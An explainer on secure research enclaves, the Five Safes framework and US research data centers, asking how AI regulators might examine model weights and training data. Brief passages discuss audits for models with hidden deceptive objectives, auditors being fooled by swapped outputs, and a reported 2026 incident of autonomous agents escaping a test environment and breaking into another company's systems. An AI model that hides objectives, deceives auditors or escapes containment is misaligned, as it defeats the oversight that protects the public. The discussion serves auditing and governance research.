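# Secure research data centers, the Five Safes, and regulators' access to AI model weights and training data

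## What is a secure research enclave, and why would an AI regulator want one?

A secure research enclave is a controlled environment in which approved people analyse sensitive material that they cannot take away. The material might be tax returns, hospital records or census forms. Researchers work on it in a locked room or over a monitored connection. They can take out results, such as a table, a chart or a few regression coefficients, once staff have checked that the results don't identify anyone. The host is whoever runs the machines and the rooms. In the United States, the best-known enclaves are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where approved researchers work on confidential federal records. In the United Kingdom, enclaves are usually called trusted research environments.

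AI regulators face a problem that looks similar. The companies that build the most capable AI models hold material that a regulator might need to see, but they have good reasons not to hand it over.

### The trouble with copies

Some questions can be answered only with confidential records. Suppose a social scientist wants to know whether families in the family courts live in more crowded homes than their neighbours do. Published court statistics count cases, and published census tables count rooms and people, but neither shows which households appear in both the court and census records. To find out, someone has to link the two sets of records family by family. ADR UK's *Census 2021 data now available inside SAIL Databank* describes family-court records for England and Wales, covering adoption, divorce and other cases, which researchers can link to the census inside a Welsh enclave.

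Records like these, with one row for each person, household or firm, go by the name of microdata. The obvious way to let outsiders use microdata is to send them the file, and the trouble is that every copy is one more that can leak. Say an agency sends a file to 100 research teams, and each copy has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. (The numbers are invented, but the compounding is real.)

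Removing names from a dataset doesn't fully protect people's privacy, because a combination of ordinary facts can still identify someone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) gives the example of a pregnant, unemployed veteran, who is much easier to find in a file about Baltimore County than in one about all of North America. An agency can make the locations less precise or remove the employment column, but then researchers who need that information can't do their studies.

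### Three ways of giving access

An agency can publish an anonymised file, license people to download a fuller one, or keep the file and let people come and work on it. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) does all three with the 2021 census of England and Wales. The table compares the census samples of individual people.

| Way of giving access | Share of people in the sample | Variables | Smallest area shown | Who can use it |
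|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a file | 1% (604,351 people) | 19 | Wales or an English region | Anyone |
| License a download | 5% (about 3 million) | 87 or 89, depending on the version | Local authorities, grouped where they have under 120,000 people | Registered users who accept a licence |
| Work inside an enclave | 10% (about 6.2 million) | 189 | Local authority | Accredited researchers |

NIST calls open publication the "release-and-forget" model, and warns that an organisation may find it difficult or impossible to recall the data afterwards. The published file therefore has to be safe against anyone, including people with better tools and more outside information than anybody has today. ONS protects its file by limiting it to 19 variables and identifying no place smaller than a region. The small sample also helps because, as NIST points out, a snooper looking for a neighbour cannot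 know whether the neighbour is in the file. But removing detail and using a small sample also make the statistics weaker.

A licence lets the agency release more detailed data than it could release openly. It is a legally binding agreement that may forbid users to identify anyone, link the file to other data or pass it on. According to the UK Data Service, which distributes the licensed census files, these files differ from open data because they may carry a residual risk of disclosure. The agency manages that risk by threatening to penalise users who break the agreement. However, a licence doesn't protect the data if a laptop is stolen, and the agency cannot monitor what happens on the user's own computer.

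Inside an enclave, the detail roughly doubles again, to 189 variables and single local authorities. The UK Data Service has run its own enclave, SecureLab, since 2011, for data that its page *What is SecureLab* describes as too detailed, sensitive or confidential for its download licences. In an enclave, the host relies on keeping the file and on controls over projects, people, settings, data and outputs, known as the Five Safes. ONS also keeps the whole census, including personal identifiers, for accredited researchers who can prove that the samples are not good enough for a major linkage project or one with major public policy impact.

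People get more detailed data if they accept tighter limits on how they use it. The version they can use however they like has 19 facts about each person, and the version they can't take out of the building has ten times as many.

### What an AI developer has to guard

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines those numbers with whatever the user types. The numbers start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The resulting numbers are the model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

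Anyone with the weights, the matching software and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission, filters or monitoring. They can also train it further for purposes the developer would refuse. The weights are the product of all the computing power, data collection and engineering that went into the model, and they can be copied. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports RAND's point that a thief can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make.

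Some developers publish their models' weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls these models open and contrasts them with closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or a programming interface. Closed models are harder for a regulator to access, since it can download an open model's weights, although the training data may still be out of reach.

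Rivals can already copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Since developers have to worry about people who see only the answers, it isn't surprising that they worry more about anyone who might see the weights.

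Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. A thief needs essentially all of the weights to get a working model, but even a small part of the training data can do harm if it leaks. A single document may contain someone's private details, and a one-page list of the data sources and their proportions may be a trade secret.

Besides theft, Brundage and colleagues (2026) include sabotage and legal risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Hurel and colleagues describe the danger that someone with deep access tampers with a model or poisons its data. Google supported Hurel and colleagues' project, and people from AI companies took part in its workshops, so it is unlikely to have understated developers' fears. But the fears are reasonable. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access for auditors, say that auditors should work with the most sensitive assets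 inside secure evaluation environments.

### Why documents and answers may not be enough

Suppose a developer assures a regulator that its new model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users. The regulator can read the company's test reports, but the company wrote them and chose which tests to run. The regulator can also question the model, but a model can behave well under test and differently elsewhere, and a regulator who sees only text on a screen has to trust that it came from the right model.

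Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a version of this last worry. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching the swap, and access to the layers of computation nearest the input helped most. These models were much smaller and simpler than a commercial chatbot.

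As evidence from language models, Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. This directly supports the case for deep access, but because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result alone does not show how much each contributed.

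Deeper access to a model is not always what helps an auditor most. When Goyal and colleagues tested ways to measure how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing program helped more than looking deeper inside the classifier. When they tried to detect lies by four open language models, most of the benefit of access came from the first step into the hidden layers. A regulator that asks for a model's weights should therefore be able to name the claim it is checking and explain why the model's outputs aren't enough to check it. That explanation seems fairly easy to give for claims about hidden objectives or doctored answers.

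Outside testers today often get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous.

### Three senses of custody

When a developer objects to "handing over the weights", the phrase can refer to different kinds of custody: holding a copy, controlling the machine, or controlling the keys.

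Having data, in the plain sense, means holding a copy you can use. An analyst who has downloaded the licensed census file can read it anywhere, at any time, whether or not ONS approves. Encryption scrambles a file so that, according to NIST, only the party with the key can view the data. A thief who steals an encrypted file of model weights but not the key can't use the weights.

One party can therefore hold the keys while another holds the file. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage for this reason. A developer might store encrypted weights in a cloud company's data center and keep the key. The cloud company then has the disks but can't run the model, and the developer can stop everyone from using the model by withholding the key.

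Whoever controls the computer running a model can usually get at its weights, because they ordinarily have to be decrypted into the computer's memory before the model can answer a question. The operator can also decide which software runs, what the logs record and who may log in. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected part of a computer that is meant to stop the operator from reading what is inside it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a design that loads the weights, the test questions and the testing program into such an environment, then publishes cryptographic proof of which model took which test. If the hardware protection works, the operator can run the machine without being able to read the weights.

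A person can examine something thoroughly without having custody of it in any of these senses, and researchers routinely do. The UK Data Service has a Safe Room at the University of Essex. Its guide *Access levels and conditions* explains that approved researchers can book the room and use it to reach the ONS Secure Research Service. The ONS catalogue entry *Census 2021 Individual Secure Microdata Sample* (2025) now lists the 10% census sample as available through that service. A researcher in the room can work through millions of records in as much detail as the project allows, while ONS keeps the file and controls the system that serves it. The researcher's login is a kind of key, but the host can cancel it.

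An enclave stops researchers from taking the file with them, but it can't stop them from remembering a striking row. This hardly matters for model weights, since nobody will memorise billions of numbers, but it matters a good deal for a training method simple enough to describe in one sentence.

### The question, and an awkward difference

Could a regulator examine a developer's weights and training data this way, closely enough to check a safety claim, while the developer keeps the copy, the machine and the keys? If the developer can't safely keep all three, which would have to move, and to whom?

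Enclaves were developed for statistics about large numbers of people, so the census can't settle this question. Title 44 of the U.S. Code (2022) defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups". It classes regulatory and law-enforcement uses that affect a particular identifiable respondent as nonstatistical, and the 2026 text keeps that wording. Agencies promise the people and firms who supply data for statistics that nobody will use it against them. A regulator examining an AI company wants to do almost exactly what that promise rules out. The statute covers information that agencies collect under the promise, so it would not stop a legislature from setting up an enclave for AI examinations on another legal basis. But existing enclaves developed their practices and safeguards under rules like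 these.

Aggregating results also protects individuals in a large dataset, but it can't protect a single firm in the same way. A host can release an average over six million people because it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A finding that one company's model has a hidden objective is about that company, and it is useless to the regulator if nobody can tell which company it concerns.

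It also matters who hosts the research. ONS has little to gain or lose from what a visiting researcher finds about crowded homes. A developer that hosts its own examination has a lot at stake, and it controls the computer the examiner depends on. Something close to this happened in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Unlike the researcher in Essex, who could work with the data being studied, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

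## What are the Five Safes, and how do they work together?

The Five Safes is a way of planning access to confidential data. It splits the decision about whether certain people should see certain records into smaller decisions about the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. The UK's government and universities use it to describe all their general-purpose enclaves for health and social science, and statistical offices in countries including Mexico and Norway have also adopted it.

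The Five Safes framework dates from early 2003, when the board of ONS considered a proposal for a virtual research data centre, where academics could analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the proposal came with a framework of four dimensions: projects, people, settings and outputs. A fifth, data, was added by 2008 so that ONS could describe everything it released in the same terms, including files open to anyone. People first called the framework the ONS security model. The present name dates from the early 2010s and, according to the Five Safes website, came from Statistics New Zealand.

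Felix Ritchie, the economist who devised the Five Safes, has explained and defended the framework ever since. He knows its history better than almost anyone, but he isn't a neutral judge of its critics.

### Five questions

In *The 'Five Safes'*, Ritchie describes the kind of meeting the framework was meant to improve. An organisation wants to let researchers use its data. The statisticians steer the discussion towards anonymisation, the IT staff want to specify the computers, and the people who collected the data worry about who will use it and why. Each group's answer depends on the others', so it's hard to know where to start.

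The framework gives each group its own question. The questions below follow Ritchie's wording loosely, and the controls are typical of an enclave.

| Dimension | Question | A control that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | A panel reviews the purpose, ethics and public benefit of each application |
| Safe people | How far can the host trust the researchers to use the data properly? | Researchers take compulsory training before they get access |
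| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Researchers work on an isolated system and cannot copy files out of it |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Staff remove names and make locations less precise |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Staff review each table before it leaves |

Ritchie calls the controls on projects, people and settings managerial, and those on data and outputs statistical.

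Each group considers its question separately, assuming that colleagues can deliver whatever the other four dimensions turn out to need. When judging whether a project is appropriate, for example, the reviewer should assume that suitable people and facilities can be found, and decide whether the purpose is a good one. Ritchie does not accept "it depends on who is doing it" as an answer at this stage. Once each group has an answer, they compare their answers and check that the plan works as a whole.

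Staff can't blur the linked records much without ruining the study of crowded homes and the family courts. That's fine as a provisional answer, but it means the controls on the room, the researchers and the results have to be strong. If the organisation has no secure room, the plan fails at the joint check, even though everyone gave an acceptable answer to their own question.

### Scales, with no pass mark

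According to Green and Ritchie, organisations in the early 2010s began to take "safe" in its ordinary sense and to assume that an arrangement had to be safe in every dimension, and that anything less was a danger. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016), the first detailed guide to the framework, was written partly to correct this. Ritchie describes safety as "a measure, not a state". He compares it to a good meal out, which both a Michelin-starred restaurant and a greasy spoon can provide, though they differ in price, speed and quality.

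Green and Ritchie show what this means with three versions of the same dataset.

| Version | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file | None | None | None | None | Very high (full anonymisation) |
| Licensed download | Some (online application) | Some (licence) | Some (online guidance) | None | High (for example, little geographical detail) |
| Secure facility | High (a person reviews the application) | High (compulsory training) | High (isolated environment) | High (staff review all outputs) | Minimal (staff remove direct identifiers) |

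The ONS census samples follow the same logic. An open file can be protected only by limiting the detail in the data, while a secure facility can keep that detail because it has four other strong controls.

A "none" in the table is supposed to be deliberate. Ritchie distinguishes between calling a control irrelevant and admitting that it would be relevant but isn't feasible. He prefers the admission because it shows where the data holder is accepting a limitation.

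Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, drew up a table similar to Green and Ritchie's, but they rated the controls on an openly published file in nearly the opposite way. Green and Ritchie put very high control under data and none under outputs, while Bailie and Gong put low control under data and very high control under outputs. The ratings differ because Bailie and Gong count the published file as an output and use "data" for the confidential records behind it.

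Bailie and Gong also grade an arrangement that Green and Ritchie's table leaves out. The agency builds a synthetic dataset of artificial records that resemble the real ones, and approved researchers write and test their programs on it. The agency then runs the finished program on the confidential records and checks the results before releasing them. The US Census Bureau has done this with a dataset that combines household surveys with tax and social security records. Researchers get answers from the real data without seeing it, so the agency can use moderate controls on people and settings as long as it is strict about projects and outputs.

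### Why the data often come last

Ritchie recommends deciding how much detail to leave in the data only after settling who needs it, why, and how they will access it, so he calls safe data the residual. Anonymisation used to come first because data laws depended on whether a file was "identifiable", and statisticians dominated the discussion. But staff who start with anonymisation may remove a variable the study needs, when a locked room would have protected it just as well.

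Ritchie is open about the value judgment in this order. He favours treating users' needs as the objective and confidentiality as a constraint, and making data available "if at all possible". A patient whose records are in the file might well put confidentiality first. Ritchie also accepts that setting the data last is only a suggestion. Sometimes a dataset already exists at a fixed level of detail, and everything else has to adjust to it.

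In *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, Ritchie and Tava argue for settling the project's purpose first, then the people, setting and outputs, and adjusting the data to fit. When they ask people in a training exercise to rank the five dimensions by importance, participants have made good cases for every one. Ritchie and Tava used to put people first when planning a new system, but they changed their minds after a public consultation in Australia. Most of the worries raised there were about the project, such as who decides what is in the public interest and what stops someone from reusing data that they got for an approved purpose. If the organisers can't answer such questions, Ritchie and Tava argue, there is no point in designing the rest.

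### Controls that depend on each other

Practitioners often compare the Five Safes to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a sound system. If you lower one slider, you can raise another to compensate. Ed Humpherson, who heads regulation at the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, reports in *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model* that senior leaders at ONS use this comparison. It fits the table of three datasets well, but it suggests that each slider works independently of the others.

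Green and Ritchie explain the problem with a formula. Suppose only people and settings matter. The equaliser picture amounts to

safe use = f(people, setting)

where f is some function that combines two separate amounts of protection. Green and Ritchie say the real relationship is closer to

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

The vertical bar means "given". How safe the people are and how safe the setting is depend on each other. A researcher is more likely to make a mistake on some computer systems than on others, and a technical control may work only if the researcher knows how to use it.

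Suppose a host records 40 careless mistakes a year. It expects training to halve that number and a stricter computer system to halve it again, leaving 10. But the stricter system is so awkward that untrained people photograph their screens to get their work done, and without training it only reduces the mistakes to 35. With training that explains why photographs are dangerous, the same system reduces them to 5. Nobody could have worked out either figure from separate scores for "people" and "setting".

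This is one of several reasons why Green and Ritchie refuse to combine the five dimensions into a single number. They also point out that nobody has a sensible unit for most of them, including project safety. Even for the data, where software can calculate the risk of re-identification to many decimal places, the result depends on guesses about an attacker's motives, time and outside information. Some threats, such as an authorised user selling market-sensitive figures, don't fit into the models.

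The framework's defenders are partly to blame for the equaliser picture. In an earlier paper, Ritchie wrote that readers could evaluate each dimension independently "as far possible". Green and Ritchie later wrote that the dimensions are definitely not independent. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about planning the controls and the second is about how they behave in use, but a reader could easily remember only the first.

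### The case against

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) criticized nearly everything about the Five Safes framework, including its name, while Australia was preparing to write it into law. Culnane and Rubinstein also made their case in the government's consultation on the bill.

Their basic complaint is that "safe" has no objective standard. An organisation can adopt the Five Safes and declare a dataset safe even if anyone could re-identify the people in it. Green and Ritchie reply that this is a straw man. They say the critics read "safe" as an absolute, show that absolute safety is impossible, and then dismiss the framework, which was never meant to guarantee it.

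Pointing out that the dimensions are scales answers only part of the criticism from Culnane and colleagues. They do say that truly safe data would mean deleting all of it, but they also say that any real arrangement sits somewhere on a scale, and that organisations can't apply such a scale consistently because nobody has defined it. Green and Ritchie agree that there are no measurements, but call their absence "an essential strength" because it forces decision-makers to gather evidence and build agreement. Bailie and Gong, who like the framework, also concede that it lacks measurements.

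The point stands, and the argument is about how much it matters. It probably matters little to an experienced statistical office planning its own enclave, but it matters more to an outsider trying to judge someone else's. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless.

Culnane and colleagues also complain that the framework does not favor strong technical measures. Their main example is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can change when one person's record changes, usually achieved by adding controlled random noise. An older technique, k-anonymity, makes each record share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Culnane and colleagues say attacks have defeated k-anonymity, yet a host could use either technique and call the result safe data.

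They are right about the framework but overconfident about differential privacy as an alternative. They claim that an agency no longer needs the Five Safes where it releases totals with differential privacy. Bailie and Gong show why that claim is too strong. Differential privacy describes how information was produced, not who receives it, why they want it or where they keep it. Nor does it depend on how sensitive the records are, so a table about a stigmatised disease and a log of coffee-shop customers' milk preferences can carry the same guarantee. It is a good tool for parts of two of the five dimensions, but a host has to look outside the Five Safes to learn that it's a better tool than k-anonymity.

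Culnane and colleagues say that the framework encourages an organisation to assess risk once and then stop, even though a researcher's motives may change, or someone may publish another dataset that makes the first one easier to re-identify. They contrast this with cryptography, where specialists rate a key length as adequate until a certain date, against an attacker of a certain strength. Green and Ritchie barely answer this criticism. Their list of questions includes what happens to the data when a project ends, but no part of the framework sets a date for reassessing the risk. This is less of a problem for an enclave than for a published file, because the host can tighten the rules or cancel a login if it notices that the risk has changed.

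Finally, they propose replacing the graphic equaliser metaphor with a house of cards, in which one failure brings down the rest. Of the five safes, they worry most about people. Researchers write their own project descriptions, so a dishonest researcher can make a bad project look good. A dishonest researcher with a remote connection can also record the screen. Even honest people get curious about a neighbour, especially if they don't expect to get caught.

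Both sides agree that the controls depend on each other. The house of cards is a better warning than the equaliser, but it overstates the damage, because a host that loses one control hasn't necessarily lost all five. In a physical room with no outside connection, a dishonest researcher can take away roughly what they can remember, as Culnane and colleagues acknowledge, and staff still see every table before it leaves. But it would be a mistake to treat the five controls as independent and multiply their probabilities of failure.

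### More safes, or better ones

Several groups have tried to improve the framework by adding dimensions. In 2019, the Australian Computer Society suggested five more: safe organisations, lifecycle, outcomes, use and response. Other writers have proposed "safe law", arguing that obeying the law is an absolute requirement that an organisation shouldn't trade off against anything else.

Green and Ritchie think most of the proposed additions overlap with the existing dimensions, and that adding more makes it harder to consider each one separately. It's hard to see what "safe law" would cover that a proper review of the project wouldn't. They are more sympathetic to the problems behind the proposals. "Safe response" covers what to do after a breach, which an organisation could easily forget to plan. "Safe lifecycle" covers how the sensitivity of data changes over time, which partly addresses the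 critics' complaint about one-off assessments.

The UK Health Data Research Alliance suggested adding "safe return", under which an enclave could send a result back to the hospital that supplied the data, so that the hospital could identify and treat the patient. Output checks are normally meant to stop results from identifying anyone, but safe return works only if the hospital can tell whom the result is about. Green and Ritchie see this as simply a wider class of output, but they accept that it opens up new uses for enclaves.

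In July 2023 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation also recommended that the UK Statistics Authority review the framework, because technology had changed in twenty years and researchers were linking data in more complicated ways. Humpherson later suggested changing "safe projects" to "safe programmes". A researcher who wants to study wealth and health, for example, may not know in advance which variables will matter. Under project-by-project approval, a researcher who picks the wrong ones has to apply again, which approval for a broader programme would avoid.

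Ritchie, whom Humpherson consulted, added that the threat of such delays gives researchers a strong incentive to ask for as much data as possible at the start. Strict control of projects can therefore loosen control of data. This is an example of the dependence in Green and Ritchie's formula, which the equaliser picture leaves out.

Bailie and Gong instead try to give the framework a better theory by connecting it to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its social setting. For example, a patient can share medical details with a doctor, but it would violate the patient's privacy if an employer got the same information. The norms depend on five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it is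 shared.

Bailie and Gong point out that an enclave normally involves two flows. Detailed data go from the agency to the researchers, and then results go from the agency or the researchers to the public. The people dimension covers who receives the first flow, the data dimension covers what it contains, and the outputs dimension covers what the second contains. Projects and settings are the conditions under which information moves. Bailie and Gong admit that the match is inexact, but it helps explain why practitioners will accept a riskier arrangement for a project of great public value. A pure theory of risk can't explain this, because a project's value doesn't make a leak any less likely. Practitioners must also be judging whether the risk is worth taking.

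The comparison also shows that the Five Safes has no dimension for the sender of the data, which contextual integrity does examine. It leaves the sender out because it is a self-assessment, and assumes that the organisation using it is the one that holds the data. Bailie and Gong note that this is too simple even for statistical offices, since they often get records from other agencies and a Five Safes assessment doesn't cover the risks of that earlier transfer. They also suggest that agencies could use surveys and interviews to find out which data flows the public thinks are acceptable. That would give hosts some evidence beyond their own opinion, but not evidence of how likely a leak is.

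### What happened when Australia made it law

South Australia put the Five Safes into a statute in 2016, and the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 built on similar ideas. The Australian federal government went furthest with its Data Availability and Transparency Act, which received Royal Assent on 30 March 2022 after an official inquiry in 2017 and years of consultation.

Australia's *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* drops the word "safe" and sets out five data-sharing principles, on the project, people, setting, data and output. Before sharing, an agency must consider matters such as whether the project serves the public interest and whether the recipient has had data breaches before. It may share only the data reasonably necessary for the purpose. It must also be satisfied that it has applied the principles so that the risks, "when viewed as a whole", are appropriately mitigated.

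Like the Five Safes, the Act sets no standard for measuring safety. It requires that projects be appropriate, that data go only to appropriate persons, that the environment be appropriately controlled, and that the data have appropriate protections. But the Act adds penalties, including up to five years in prison for recklessly sharing data without authorisation under the scheme.

Hardly anyone has used Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022. iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat* reports that agencies had registered eight agreements under the Act. The Department of Finance's official review, *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), found that by August 2024 agencies had used it to create only one data asset, on disability. A June 2024 survey of 19 federal agencies found more than 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act,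 although some may predate it.

The independent reviewer, Stephen King, blamed this on the system around the five principles rather than the principles themselves. He found that system complex, prescriptive and entirely voluntary for the agencies that hold the data. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Data Availability and Transparency (DATA) Scheme* (2023) states that those agencies "have no duty to share". If they refuse a request, they only have to give the accredited user their reasons. Many also already had their own arrangements and knew how to use them. King wants a simpler law based more on principles, with agencies agreeing to share by default and refusing only on limited, reviewable grounds. The Australian experience is therefore decent evidence that a framework for sharing data safely won't make a reluctant holder share it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the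 framework keeps data safe, because so little data has passed through it.

Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026) notes that the statutory review of the Act reached parliament on 3 March 2026. In mid-2026 the government was still considering its response, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*. Unless parliament acts, the law expires on 1 April 2027.

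The Act also limits what the data may be used for. It allows sharing for delivering government services, informing policy and programs, and research and development. It rules out enforcement, including detecting or investigating an offence or a breach that carries a financial penalty. In 2023, Green and Ritchie confined their analysis to the public sector and to research uses such as producing statistics, because they thought that operational uses, including AI modelling, raised different problems.

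## How does a Federal Statistical Research Data Center work?

Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are locked rooms, mostly on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve banks. The records that researchers use there stay on a government server elsewhere. The Census Bureau manages the network in partnership with other federal statistical agencies and the institutions that provide the rooms. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page gave the number of centers as 37 in February 2026.

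In the early 1990s, outsiders who wanted to use the Census Bureau's confidential business records had to work at its headquarters near Washington. McGuckin, Pakes and colleagues, in *Expanding Access to Census Data*, described a plan for a pilot center in the Bureau's Boston office. According to the Bureau's *Boston* page, the center opened in 1994 and moved to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, in 2002. Downs (2015) reported in *Census Bureau Opens 20th Research Data Center in Wisconsin* that the network had reached 20 centers by October 2015. In 2018 Congress passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (the Evidence Act), which told the government to create one standard application process for confidential data from any federal statistical agency.

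### Getting a project approved

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a new factory pushes up wages at the older factories nearby. She needs records on individual factories, which the Bureau doesn't publish. She would normally start by talking to the administrator of her nearest center, who helps researchers write proposals. She then applies through the Standard Application Process (SAP), a website that lists and takes applications for confidential datasets from 16 federal statistical agencies. The SAP Governance Board's *2025 SAP Annual Report* counts 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the site opened in December 2022.

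The agencies share a website, but each still decides on requests for its own data. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) lists six criteria that the White House budget office set for all the agencies. A proposal must have a statistical purpose, respect any restrictions on the dataset, limit the risk of identifying anyone, show that public data wouldn't be enough, and be feasible. The agency must also consider whether the project would damage trust in the agency.

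The Census Bureau also requires that the project benefit the Bureau. According to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* page, at least two subject specialists read each proposal, other staff check the policy and disclosure risks, and the Bureau takes at most twelve weeks to decide. Most Census data on businesses contain tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would probably have to approve the factory study too.

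The benefit requirement comes from the U.S. Code, which lets the Census Bureau use outsiders as temporary staff if they "assist the Bureau in performing the work authorized by this title". Legally, a visiting economist is helping the Bureau do its job, and her proposal has to explain how. An interesting question about wages isn't enough, but she might offer to show that a survey misses small factories, or to work out a better way of adjusting for firms that don't reply.

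*The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026), which contains the rules for working in a center, states that the Bureau uses researchers "to further its agenda" and that nobody has a right to be a researcher there. This is sensible for a statistical agency, but a regulator could hardly work under the same terms, because few companies would see a benefit in being investigated.

### Becoming temporary staff

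Once the Bureau approves the project, the economist applies for Special Sworn Status, the legal standing that lets an outsider see the records. Even if she is a citizen, she must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months. She must also belong to a US institution. She provides fingerprints, lists the places where she has lived, worked, studied and travelled, and sits for an interview. The Bureau reviews her application first, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts the final review. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for the process. If she later works abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends her status.

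She also swears a lifelong oath to protect the data. If she discloses confidential information, she can be fined up to $250,000, imprisoned for up to five years, or both, the same penalties a regular Census employee faces. The confidentiality statute still gives the maximum fine as $5,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains that a general federal law on fines may override that figure, and the Bureau's handbook uses the higher one.

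Special Sworn Status lets her use only the datasets in her approved proposal, and only for the research it describes. If she also wants to study restaurants, she needs a new proposal or the Bureau's permission to expand the project, which it rarely gives. The handbook warns that "casual browsing of confidential data is illegal". She also has to renew her status every year and repeat training in confidentiality, tax data and cybersecurity.

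In July 2026, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on their data security requirements. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* gives the deadline as 8 September.

The consultation concerned the forms and training that people complete after an agency approves their application, and the agencies proposed to extend the existing collection. Despite its title, it wasn't a review of whether the rooms or servers are secure. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau and BEA Seek Public Input on Data Security Requirements* (2026) reports an estimate of 433 minutes per person for the Census Bureau's paperwork and training, up from 345 minutes in *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2023), the agencies' original justification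 for collecting the forms. The agencies received no comments when they first asked the public about the plan in November 2022.

### Screens in one place, data in another

The economist can now go to the center. The Census Bureau gives her a badge, which she must scan each time she enters, even if she is following a colleague through the door. Except in an emergency, the handbook forbids her to let anyone else in, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who forgot their badges.

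The university installs the intrusion alarms, and the Commerce Department runs the security cameras. According to the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Facilities* page, the department also inspects each center before it opens and periodically afterwards. Because researchers can view tax records there, every center must meet the IRS's security standard.

Inside, the researcher sits at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources* page explains that the records are on servers at the Bureau's computer center in Bowie, Maryland. The thin client sends her keystrokes and mouse movements to Bowie over an encrypted line and displays what comes back. When she runs a regression, the server does the calculation. She can use ordinary statistical software such as Stata, R or Python, but she has no internet or email access and can't bring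 in a laptop or a USB drive.

None of the centers has census or tax data files on site. Each room contains screens and keyboards, and perhaps a locked cabinet of printouts. The host university never has custody of the files, so the Bureau can open a center on a new campus without making another copy of the data.

The servers stop her from downloading the records, but she can read them on the screen, so the Bureau also needs to control the room. She can't take handwritten notes out of it. The printers put a warning on every page, and she must log any printout that contains tax information, then log it again when she shreds it.

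The handbook lets a researcher keep a phone with her and listen to downloaded music, but not make calls, send messages or go online. One of the Bureau's web pages allows phones only for emergencies, and another bans their use. Nearly every phone has a camera, so a phone is probably the easiest way for a dishonest researcher to take away more information than she can remember. The Bureau has to rely on its security cameras, the on-site administrator and the threat of prison to prevent this.

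The economist also needs the Bureau's help to put anything on the server. If she has her own list of factory openings, she sends it to the administrator, and Census staff load it into her project's space. Her co-authors can use the same space from other centers, and the team can exchange messages inside it.

Census staff log and monitor everything users do on the system. A host under investigation could use similar logs to see which questions the investigator asked and which files she opened.

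### Working from home

According to the handbook, some researchers on some projects can get "virtual access", which means working from home. But the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* page requires newcomers to begin their first project in a center. To work remotely after that, the economist would have to choose one workspace in her home, complete more training, and let her administrator inspect the space by video at least once a year. If she moved, she would lose access until the Bureau approved her new workspace.

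She would use her own computer to connect to the same virtual desktop on the same servers, so the files would stay on those servers. She would be less closely supervised, because there are no government cameras in her home office. Between inspections, the Bureau would have to trust her when she says there's no phone on the desk.

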